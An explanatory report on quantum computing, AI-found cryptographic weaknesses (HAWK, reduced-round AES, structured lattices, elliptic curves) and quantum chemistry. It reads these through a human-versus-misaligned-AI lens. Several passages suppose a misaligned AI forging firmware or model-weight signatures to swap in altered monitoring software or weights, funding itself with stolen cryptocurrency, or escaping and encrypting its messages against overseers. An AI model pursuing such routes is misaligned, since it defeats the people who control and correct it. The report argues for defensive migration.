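The machine could, however, decrypt messages sent years before it existed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Suppose a ministry sends a document in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2041, and a rival records it and gets a quantum computer in 2033. The rival can then read the document eight years too early, and better encryption installed in the meantime can't protect the copy it already has.

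This mainly helps the large intelligence agencies that have the archives. A misaligned AI would need access to both such an archive and the quantum computer. It might find personal secrets it could use to pressure people, or technical documents that were still valuable, but much of the rest would be out of date.

Overseers would gain even less. When an AI system runs on their own computers, they can record what it writes before it is encrypted. An AI that had escaped to other computers could protect its messages with free encryption software that resists quantum attack, so codebreaking would help overseers only if the AI had failed to use such software.

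### Forging signatures

An attacker can forge signatures only once the quantum computer exists, but each broken key is more useful because a company may use one signing key for years and millions of devices may rely on it. Babbush and colleagues list what elliptic-curve signatures protect, including software and firmware updates, the check a computer makes on its operating system when it starts, and administrators' access to cloud servers. AI developers can sign model weights in the same way, so that a data centre loads only the version they approved.

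Overseers seldom need to forge these signatures, because they or the manufacturers already have the real keys, which a misaligned AI would lack. If it could forge them, it might get a computer to accept altered monitoring software, or replace a model's approved weights with different ones. Some proposals for governing AI would have chips enforce limits on how people use them, and those limits are only as secure as the signatures on the chips' firmware. Forging signatures is the use of codebreaking that most clearly favours an AI system over the people trying to control it.

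An AI that forged the signature on a software update would still need a way to deliver the file, and a careful operator might notice that it didn't match the published copy. An AI with enough access to replace its own monitoring software might not need a forgery.

The AI wouldn't need a quantum computer for long. Once it had recovered a private key, it could use the key on a classical computer until the owner replaced it. Babbush and colleagues also describe financial systems with fixed public settings, where a single quantum computation would create a permanent back door. Access restrictions would therefore have to prevent even brief use by an AI.

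An AI could also use stolen cryptocurrency to pay for computing power or human help. Unlike a fraudulent bank payment, a blockchain payment usually can't be reversed. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin are both dormant and open to quantum attack. Many of the owners have lost their keys, so they can't move the coins to safer addresses. Human thieves could take these coins as easily as an AI could, and whoever had the first fast quantum computer would have the advantage.

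### The replacements

Post-quantum cryptography does the same jobs as RSA and elliptic curves and runs on ordinary computers. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for it. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of solving equations with small errors added. Suppose two secret numbers are 4 and 9. Three times the first plus five times the second is 57, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17, but the published equation gives the remainder as about 7. A computer could solve exact equations with school algebra, but nobody knows an efficient method, classical or quantum, for equations with errors and hundreds of unknowns. These equations also have no obvious period for Shor's algorithm to find. Researchers call this kind of cryptography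 lattice-based because solving the equations amounts to finding a nearby point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. Grover's algorithm hardly weakens these functions. SLH-DSA signatures are at least about 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature and about 2.4 kilobytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA.

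Lattices are a newer basis for security than factoring. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a cr.yp.to blog post by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, describes a 2010 design that was supposed to take 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. It turned out to be far weaker after a series of papers that each improved the attack a little. The original ML-KEM software has also needed three rounds of emergency repairs because its running time could leak secrets. Bernstein recommends using an elliptic-curve key alongside ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. The second key adds little overhead, but it protects against a failure of lattices only until someone can break the elliptic curve. AI-assisted attacks that prompted official warnings in December 2026 have strengthened the case for using both.

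### Who is left behind

Migration has gone furthest in web encryption, where the combination Bernstein recommends is already widespread, while signatures lag behind. A US executive order of June 2026 requires the government's most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and everything else to follow by 2035. Putting key exchange first makes sense for secrecy, because recorded traffic is already at risk, but signatures matter more in a contest with a misaligned AI.

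Long and colleagues cite a forecast that a machine able to break a 256-bit curve will arrive between 2027 and 2033, so the most important systems might still be using vulnerable signatures when it does. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but supports NIST's draft plan to phase out vulnerable cryptography between 2030 and 2035. An early deadline avoids relying on hardware progress being slow.

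Migrating a system to post-quantum cryptography makes it less vulnerable to a quantum computer. Post-quantum cryptography is a classical way to cancel the quantum advantage, so the third of the four conditions fails once it is in place. Longer RSA keys don't cancel that advantage. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet migrate, but by Gidney's figures, breaking it takes only about 46% more logical qubits and three times as many Toffoli gates as breaking RSA-2048.

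Some things can't migrate to quantum-resistant cryptography, including recorded traffic, dormant bitcoin, and any device with the key for checking updates built permanently into its circuits. The NSA warns that organisations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace it. That could include AI chips, because one sold in 2026 might still be in use in 2033. Manufacturers could reduce the risk by building in a post-quantum key now, even if they don't need it yet.

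### Is codebreaking more dangerous than AI?

Wadhwa and Kop argued in *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that quantum computers could expose bank records, private messages and the passwords on every computer, and called for regulation before it was too late. Part of their case was that AI was still weak, "as self-aware as a paper clip" and unable to do everyday tasks such as driving. AI agents have since advanced so much that this part of their case no longer holds.

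Wadhwa and Kop also expected quantum computers to break codes "by brute force almost instantaneously". Shor's algorithm doesn't use brute force, and even on the optimistic estimates it takes minutes or days per key. It also doesn't break hashes, which is how websites normally store passwords. They were right that preparation has to start years in advance, but the most useful preparation has turned out to be new cryptography, and regulation has mainly set the deadlines.

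Schiffer thought Shor's algorithm was unlikely to affect existential risk much, because other encryption exists and switching to it is mostly a matter of cost. That view is closer to the truth, since leaked secrets and stolen money could do enormous damage, but it is hard to see how they alone could threaten humanity's survival.

Schiffer's argument depends on people switching to the new cryptographic methods in time and on those methods remaining secure. Schiffer considered codebreaking separately from misaligned AI, but the two are more dangerous together. In the worst case, a misaligned AI can use a quantum computer while the controls on it still rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Migrating before a large quantum computer exists can prevent this, and the systems that restrain AI should be among the first to migrate.

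## What AI systems have already done to cryptography without quantum hardware

Between July and December 2026, AI models running on ordinary chips found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, in shortened versions of several ciphers, in the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, and in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. None of the attacks published so far threatens a widely used system. These attacks still matter to the balance between humans and AI, because the case for a quantum advantage in codebreaking depends on nobody finding a good classical attack.

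### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate in a NIST competition for additional signature schemes and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours.

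HAWK's public key describes a lattice, or grid of points, in scrambled form, and the private key is the information that unscrambles it. Earlier research had proved that an attacker could take a shortcut by finding an unusual symmetry of the grid, a way to map the grid onto itself. Nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found for HAWK until Mythos found one.

The estimated number of operations needed to recover the private key of HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a practice target, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion operations a second, that would cut the time from 585 years to under five minutes, although the real attack's operations are slower and a full run takes a few hours. The versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as large to regain their intended security, and HAWK's main attraction was its compactness.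 Nobody had deployed HAWK, and it has since left the competition.

The attack roughly halves the exponent in HAWK's security, just as Grover's algorithm does for a plain search. On this one scheme, a week of AI research helped attackers about as much as a quadratic quantum speedup would, and the attack runs on fast classical machines.

Mythos also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds use a technique called meet-in-the-middle. For example, suppose someone encrypts a message twice, with two separate 40-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 2⁸⁰ attempts. An attacker who knows the message can instead encrypt it with every possible first key, store the results in a table, decrypt the ciphertext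 with every possible second key, and look for a match. That takes about 2⁴¹ operations and a very large table.

At one stage of the earlier attack on AES, the attacker had to try 256 values and look up each result. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker can skip that guess. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some further shortcuts the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It is still impractical because the attacker has to get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

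| Target | Best earlier attack | Mythos's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | As many messages, 200 to 800 times less work |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ operations | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical to run |

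The attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, improved the most, going from impossible to easy. The full versions of all three ciphers remain safe. Mythos improved attacks on several other targets, including the hash function SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten.

### What the work cost and who did it

The HAWK and AES results each cost about $100,000 in computing. The person supervising the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One of the several AI agents working together dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it until both agreed that it worked.

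When first asked to attack AES, Claude responded that the known attacks could not be improved. A researcher told it that models tend to give up too early and directed it to the seven-round version of AES. The researcher sent three more substantive prompts over the next three days, mainly to keep it from pursuing easy results or switching to another cipher. Claude wrote about a billion tokens (fragments of text) in all. Checking the attack took longer than finding it. Because nobody can run the attack, two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The HAWK attack was easier to verify, since it either recovers a key or fails.

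Researchers outside the big AI companies can do similar work. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose many attacks and exact calculations weed out the false ones. Eight published designs failed at settings their designers had specified or did not meet claims their designers had made. One was a commitment scheme, which is meant to bind a sender to one message but could be opened to any message. Another was a voting protocol that failed to let coerced voters hide how they had voted. In every case, the attack exploited a mistake in how the design used a hard mathematical problem, without making the problem itself easier to solve. Attackers don't need a quantum computer to exploit such flaws, and moving to post-quantum cryptography doesn't remove them.

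### A quantum attack found on classical chips

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers on a new quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models had found for some of the lattice problems behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm exploits a pattern that makes these standards efficient.

Both standards hide a secret in equations with small errors. In an unstructured system, every coefficient in the equations is random, so 512 equations with 512 unknowns contain 262,144 separate numbers. The smallest version of ML-KEM arranges its coefficients in blocks. Each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place, with the sign flipped on the number that wraps round, so 3, 5, 1, 7 becomes −7, 3, 5, 1. This means 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144, which makes structured lattices fast and their keys small. The smallest public key in FrodoKEM, a well-known unstructured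 system, is about 9.6 kilobytes, compared with 0.8 for ML-KEM. But the repetition also gives structured lattices a pattern, and large quantum speedups usually depend on one.

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. This number grows faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than 2ⁿ. The table compares these rates, using base-2 logarithms. The multiplier of 20 in the fourth column is invented to show the effect of a large constant.

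| Size n | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log n) | Quasi-polynomial, n^(20 log n) | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹²⁸⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

With the large multiplier, the quasi-polynomial method is slower than the exponential one at the first two sizes and faster at the third. The new lattice attack also becomes faster only at larger sizes, but those are far beyond any in use. Its advantage comes from longer blocks, whereas the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep each block at length 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks, which makes the attack's exponent larger.

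The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating how many operations it would need. Even for the smallest versions of the two standards, and on assumptions that favour the attacker, the estimate was far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls this scale "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that outperform others only on problems too large ever to occur. NIST chose the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

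Researchers may well improve the attack, as CIRG expects. Between 2012 and 2026, they cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of about 44,000, or 2¹⁵. But the lattice attack would have to become more than 2⁸⁰⁰ times more efficient just to match the attacks that cryptographers already knew. That would take another new idea, because tuning the circuits won't achieve it.

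### Less trust in structured lattices, more in unstructured ones

Before November, cryptographers could hope that the pattern in structured lattices gave a quantum attacker no substantial help. They no longer can, although the standards remain as hard to break in practice as before. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods available.

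The Claude models found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and three other papers released the same day strengthened the theoretical case for the lattices' security. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour. A failed search is still weaker evidence than a proof, and its value depends on how hard the models tried. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which cryptographic systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt, which would make such failures much more informative.

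*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls asking why standards bodies would "dance on the ledge" with structured lattices when larger keys would let them use a problem less likely to have a clever solution. Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, but saw no imminent danger because the attack requires a quantum computer and enormous resources, and systems that use the new standards generally pair them with older methods. CIRG recommends continuing the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and making each method easy to replace. NIST has already chosen HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for key exchange.

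AI has contributed to classical attacks on structured lattices too. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) lists ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The paper rewrites the problem's equations as a large network of yes-or-no constraints, then applies the kind of mathematics behind OpenAI's new method for 3SAT. For some versions of the problem, the running time grows slightly more slowly than an exponential. The argument assumes that another result is correct, and the method would help only at astronomical problem sizes. Like the quantum algorithm, it shows that AI can find theoretical weaknesses well before anyone can use them.

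### The warning of December 2

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin reported that the agencies also said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. The NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, so the list is weak evidence of what the companies found.

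The announcement caused confusion, partly because many readers connected it with the lattice papers. Bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to stronger encryption. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to migrate quickly.

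On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so fixing a bug won't remove them. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to migrate their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and their critical systems even sooner. Moving the date forward is expensive, which suggests that they take the findings seriously.

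The statement omits which systems are affected, which models found the weaknesses, how the attacks work, what resources they would require, and exactly when the companies discovered them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings matter only to specialists, like the attack on seven-round AES, or whether a well-funded attacker could use them.

Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report of a weakness in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. EconoTimes cautions that this doesn't establish a breach of Bitcoin, bank transactions or communications. Elliptic-curve systems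 use many curves and settings, and the reports don't show how many people rely on the weak version.

### Should the research slow down?

The US government may restrict this kind of work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, lists three measures under consideration. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, AI companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these measures would be binding or who would enforce them. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request.

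OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees what in codebreaking research. One reason for caution is that a written-up attack is a small file that a spy could steal. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites an Axios report that theft by China is a major concern behind the government's response. The companies reportedly told officials that they had progressed much faster on the relevant mathematics than they had expected.

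*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports holding back details of an attack while defenders prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. It also calls for closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. Goldwasser argues that people trust today's cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it, and that stopping American research wouldn't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells tools for computing on encrypted data, a field that relies heavily on structured lattices.

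The reported dates support Goldwasser. If OpenAI largely reproduced Anthropic's discovery within a month or so, secrecy may protect a finding only until the next capable laboratory looks for it. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Withholding a known attack still makes sense, because even a few months help defenders replace the most important keys. Halting the search is harder to defend, because it leaves the remaining weaknesses for whoever finds them next, and AI companies would know less about which codes their own models can break. An overseer who relies on signatures to control an AI system needs to know whether that system could forge them.

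The joint statement quotes Goldwasser's argument, but it also says both companies are adding safeguards to stop their internal and commercial models from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards limit the people who use a model, but it is much less certain whether they would restrain a misaligned model that worked out an attack for its own purposes.

### How far AI can stand in for a quantum computer

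AI can find some secrets by guessing them, without breaking a code. Before Anthropic released its lattice papers, someone who had seen them posted a hash of the main title, a short fingerprint meant to prove knowledge of the title without revealing it. Aaronson recounts that another person recovered the title by having two AI models guess until one guess matched the hash. The title has 16 words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁷⁵ titles of that length, and even Grover's quantum algorithm would take more than 10³⁷ steps to search them. The AI models succeeded by considering only titles that a lattice researcher might write. This method works on predictable secrets, including many passwords, but not on randomly chosen keys.

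Published findings on breaking the mathematics itself support only a modest version of the claim that AI can replace a quantum computer. The attack on HAWK matches what Grover's algorithm would offer, but only for that one scheme. The attacks on shortened ciphers don't extend to the full ones, and no published AI result provides a practical classical attack on RSA or on the elliptic curves in common use, where Shor's algorithm gives a quantum computer its main advantage. The undisclosed weaknesses could be much stronger evidence. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, AI has found a classical way to attack at least a small part of the cryptography that people expected to need Shor's algorithm to break.

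The evidence that AI can design quantum attacks is better, because anyone can inspect it. The lattice algorithm is a new quantum method for attacking systems that cryptographers had chosen for their resistance to quantum computers, and AI models found it without a large quantum computer to experiment on. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can also make quantum circuits more efficient. In the system it describes, language models propose circuits and a separate program checks and scores them. In seven of eight tasks, from chemistry to optimisation, the resulting circuits needed fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than the best known designs.

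The eighth task was modular inversion, a step in the quantum attack on elliptic curves. Adding two points on a curve involves a division, but the arithmetic keeps only remainders. With remainders after division by 17, for example, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 7, because 5 × 7 is 35, which leaves a remainder of 1. Classical programs find the 7 by repeatedly checking a value and using the result to choose the next step. A quantum circuit can't do this with a value in superposition, so it has to include the gates for every possible choice. It also can't erase its intermediate results directly, so they occupy qubits until the circuit reverses the steps that produced them. Language models found a new way to arrange this reversal, which made a fast classical method called divsteps practical for quantum circuits.

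Each classical attack that AI finds on RSA or elliptic curves makes a quantum computer less valuable, because it leaves less that only a quantum computer can break. A practical quantum attack on ML-KEM would make one more valuable by restoring the advantage that migration takes away. For now, the lattice attack requires far too much computation to have that effect.

A classical attack is also harder to see coming. Building a large quantum computer takes years, and companies publish their roadmaps. An AI system can find a mathematical weakness in a week, on chips that look like any others, and whoever obtains the method can use it immediately if it needs little enough computing power. A misaligned AI that found such a weakness would not need quantum hardware to exploit it, so keeping it away from that hardware would make no difference. Until December 2026, an organisation could plan its migration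 around forecasts of when quantum computers would mature. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported affect current systems and not the post-quantum standards, so organisations can no longer use those forecasts to judge how long it is safe to wait.

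## Who gains if chemistry and materials can be simulated on a quantum computer?

A quantum computer that could calculate how molecules and materials behave might help its user design a drug, a battery or a better chip. Most of the benefit would go to people and companies with laboratories and factories, because a simulation can identify a promising substance but can't make it, and an AI system with simulation alone would gain much less. Classical methods, some based on AI, can also now handle the best-known chemical problem that people expected would require a quantum computer.

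### Why electrons overwhelm an ordinary computer

Describing a group of particles that each have two possible states, such as spins that point up or down, takes one amplitude for every combination of states, just as it does for qubits. Fifty particles require 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.1 quadrillion, which is roughly the limit for the largest supercomputers. For 100 particles, the number rises to about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that updated a billion billion amplitudes every second would take 40,000 years to update them all once.

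Electrons in a molecule cause the same difficulty. They occupy regions called orbitals, each with two places for electrons of opposite spin. A quantum computer can assign a qubit to each place, with 1 for occupied and 0 for empty. The qubits carry the amplitudes physically, so nobody has to store them as a list. The machine applies gates that change these amplitudes as they would change in the molecule, and the user then measures a single property, such as the molecule's energy.

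Chemists usually want the energy of the ground state, the arrangement of electrons with the lowest energy. They compare these energies at different stages of a reaction to calculate how fast it runs. The rate depends exponentially on the energy differences. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, the standard known as chemical accuracy, changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 5 kilocalories per mole changes it about 4,600-fold.

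A quantum computer can find a molecule's energy by phase estimation, which the HHL algorithm also uses. When the molecule is in a state of definite energy, its amplitudes rotate at a rate proportional to that energy, and a quantum Fourier transform turns the rate into a number.

### The trouble with the starting state

The case for an exponential speedup is strongest for dynamics, meaning how a quantum system changes over time. Simulating the right system of particles can reproduce any quantum computation, including Shor's algorithm, so a classical method that could simulate every such system efficiently could also factor large numbers efficiently. In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026), the theorist James Whitfield says that quantum computers are likely to have an advantage in dynamics, and that nobody should have expected one in calculating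 a single ground-state energy.

A quantum advantage is harder to argue for in finding ground states, because phase estimation needs a starting state that already resembles the answer. The chance that a run returns the right energy equals the square of the overlap between the starting state and the true ground state. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, calculated this chance for FeMoco, a metal cluster that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. With the best simple starting state they found, the chance was about one in 10 million.

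Better starting states exist, but finding one may already solve most of the problem. If a molecule has 100 nearly independent parts and the guess for each part has a 90% chance of success, the guess for the whole molecule has about a 0.003% chance. Improving each part to 99.9% raises the total to 90%, but a classical method that can describe the parts that well will usually get the energy nearly right too. An exponential quantum advantage requires molecules for which a good guess is easy to find but hard to improve classically. Lee and colleagues, who included researchers from Google's and Amazon's quantum computing laboratories, concluded that the evidence for such an advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found".

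The paper also tests a way to avoid guessing, in which the machine starts with an easier problem whose ground state is known and slowly changes it into the real one. For a small model of two iron atoms on 24 qubits, the time this took varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the easier problem chosen. It took less time than the energy measurement only when the easier problem already included the interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits.

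### FeMoco, from 180 million qubits to 7,000

*Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) made FeMoco the standard test of quantum chemistry. It estimated that simulating the molecule would take only 111 logical qubits but about 180 million physical ones, nearly all of them for producing magic states. Even that estimate assumed a logical gate every 10 nanoseconds, about a hundredth of the time Google's Willow chip takes for one round of error checks. *Qubitization of Arbitrary Basis Quantum Chemistry Leveraging Sparsity and Low Rank Factorization* (2019) estimates that producing the magic states alone would take the equivalent of a billion qubits running for two weeks.

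Later estimates are much lower. *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024) cites one that uses tensor hypercontraction, a way to compress the enormous table of repulsions between electrons. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work further by estimating the square root of a small energy instead of the energy itself. If the energy is 0.0001 and must be known to within 1%, a direct measurement has to be accurate to 0.000001. The square root is 0.01 and only has to be accurate to 0.00005, a margin of error 50 times larger.

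| Estimate | Orbitals in the model | Physical qubits | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiher and colleagues, 2016 | 54 | 180 million | 130 days |
| Tensor hypercontraction, 2020 | 76 | 4 million | 4 days |
| Low and colleagues, 2025 | 76 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |

(The 2016 figures are for an accuracy about ten times stricter than the others. At the looser standard, the run would take 12 days.)

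For the 54-orbital model, the number of Toffoli gates fell about 150,000-fold between 2017 and 2025. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) describes circuits that would shorten the 8.6-hour run to about 7.8 hours. The cat-qubit figures come from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, who also work at Alice & Bob. They assume that accidental flips between 0 and 1 occur at a rate of about one in 10¹⁶. If the rate were one in 10¹¹, the smaller model would need about 12,000 qubits.

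### Chemists got there first

The chemist Garnet Chan explains in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026) that a laptop could solve the 54-orbital model in a few hours, because the model left out the unpaired electrons that make the real cluster difficult. Chan's group built the 76-orbital model to correct this. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated its ground-state energy on classical computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*.

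The model's 113 electrons can occupy its orbitals in more than 10³⁵ ways. Zhai and colleagues realised that each low-energy state was fairly simple and that the hard part was choosing among them. The spins of the seven iron atoms can point up or down in 35 relevant arrangements, and the possible positions of the electrons bring the number of starting configurations to 78,750. The team tested all of them roughly, kept 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods until three candidates remained, whose energies were too close to tell apart.

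They then used two methods with different weaknesses. One starts from a single configuration and adds corrections for pairs, triples and larger groups of electrons that move together. The other arranges the orbitals in a chain and limits how much information passes between neighbours. Their predictions differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. This classical work made the quantum calculation less necessary. It also made it easier by producing a starting state with an overlap of about 0.45, so a quantum computer would need only a few runs, compared with millions using Lee and colleagues' guess.

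The result has no formal error bound, because both predictions extrapolate from smaller calculations. Zhai and colleagues estimate that their main calculations would take 46 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer at full efficiency. They estimate that a version without extrapolation would take 22.9 hours, longer than Low and colleagues' quantum run. Whitfield objects that chemists can work out any one system with 20 years of effort, but that this doesn't show the solution will transfer to others. Chan replies that similar methods have worked on related clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, and that no enzyme contains a larger cluster of this kind.

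Classical calculations can also settle on a wrong answer that looks right. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) rechecked published energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. One was at least 20 kilocalories per mole too high, although the calculation had passed the usual test for having finished. A quantum computer with a good starting state gives an energy with a known margin of error, which is an advantage even without an exponential speedup.

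Quantum simulation may still be too expensive. Koh and colleagues compared the costs of quantum and classical computing for seven molecules, pricing the quantum computer at the $7,000 an hour that Amazon charges for sole use of a 36-qubit machine. This assumption favors quantum computing, since the calculations need millions of qubits. Classical computing was still cheaper for six of the molecules. For the seventh, FeMoco, the break-even price ranged from $721 to $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated the classical calculations.

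### AI as the classical substitute

Neural networks can now replace the list of amplitudes by calculating the amplitude for any given set of occupied orbitals. A program calculates the average energy over a sample of these sets and adjusts the network's weights to lower that energy. No state has less energy than the ground state, so a lower result is always closer to the ground-state energy. The method works when the amplitudes follow a pattern that the network can learn, and nobody can guarantee that they will.

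*Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) applies QiankunNet, which uses the same kind of network as language models, to iron–sulfur clusters, the family that includes FeMoco. *Large-scale Neural Network Quantum States for ab initio Quantum Chemistry Simulations* (2025) adapts similar methods to the Fugaku supercomputer. In 2026 another team combined QiankunNet with a conventional sampling method and ran it on FeMoco for 1.75 hours, using 1,280 supercomputer nodes. At Koh and colleagues' price of about 4 cents per core-hour, that run would cost around $56,000. They estimate that a trapped-ion quantum computer would take 33 hours, which would cost $232,000. The comparison is rough because the supercomputer's cores differ from the ones they priced.

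Other AI models do not calculate how electrons behave. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from patterns in structures that scientists have already measured. MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2025, proposes new crystals with properties the user requests. A laboratory made one material it proposed for a target stiffness and measured a stiffness within 20% of that target. In May 2025, Meta and its partners released the results of more than 100 million approximate calculations on molecules. Models trained on such data can predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the method that produced the data.

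These models reproduce the errors in their training data, and the approximations are least reliable for metals with many unpaired electrons. More accurate training data, which Tomašev and colleagues hope quantum computers will supply, could therefore improve them. Some teams already combine quantum computers with neural networks. *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026) describes a system in which a quantum computer generates candidates for the important configurations and QiankunNet refines them. In *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States*, Provazza, Knitter and colleagues (2026) trained a network on noisy quantum data about a nickel-catalysed reaction. The network gave the right energies where the usual processing gave badly wrong ones, and it cut the estimated classical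 computation by about 99%. Provazza, Knitter and their colleagues all work at IonQ, which sells quantum computers.

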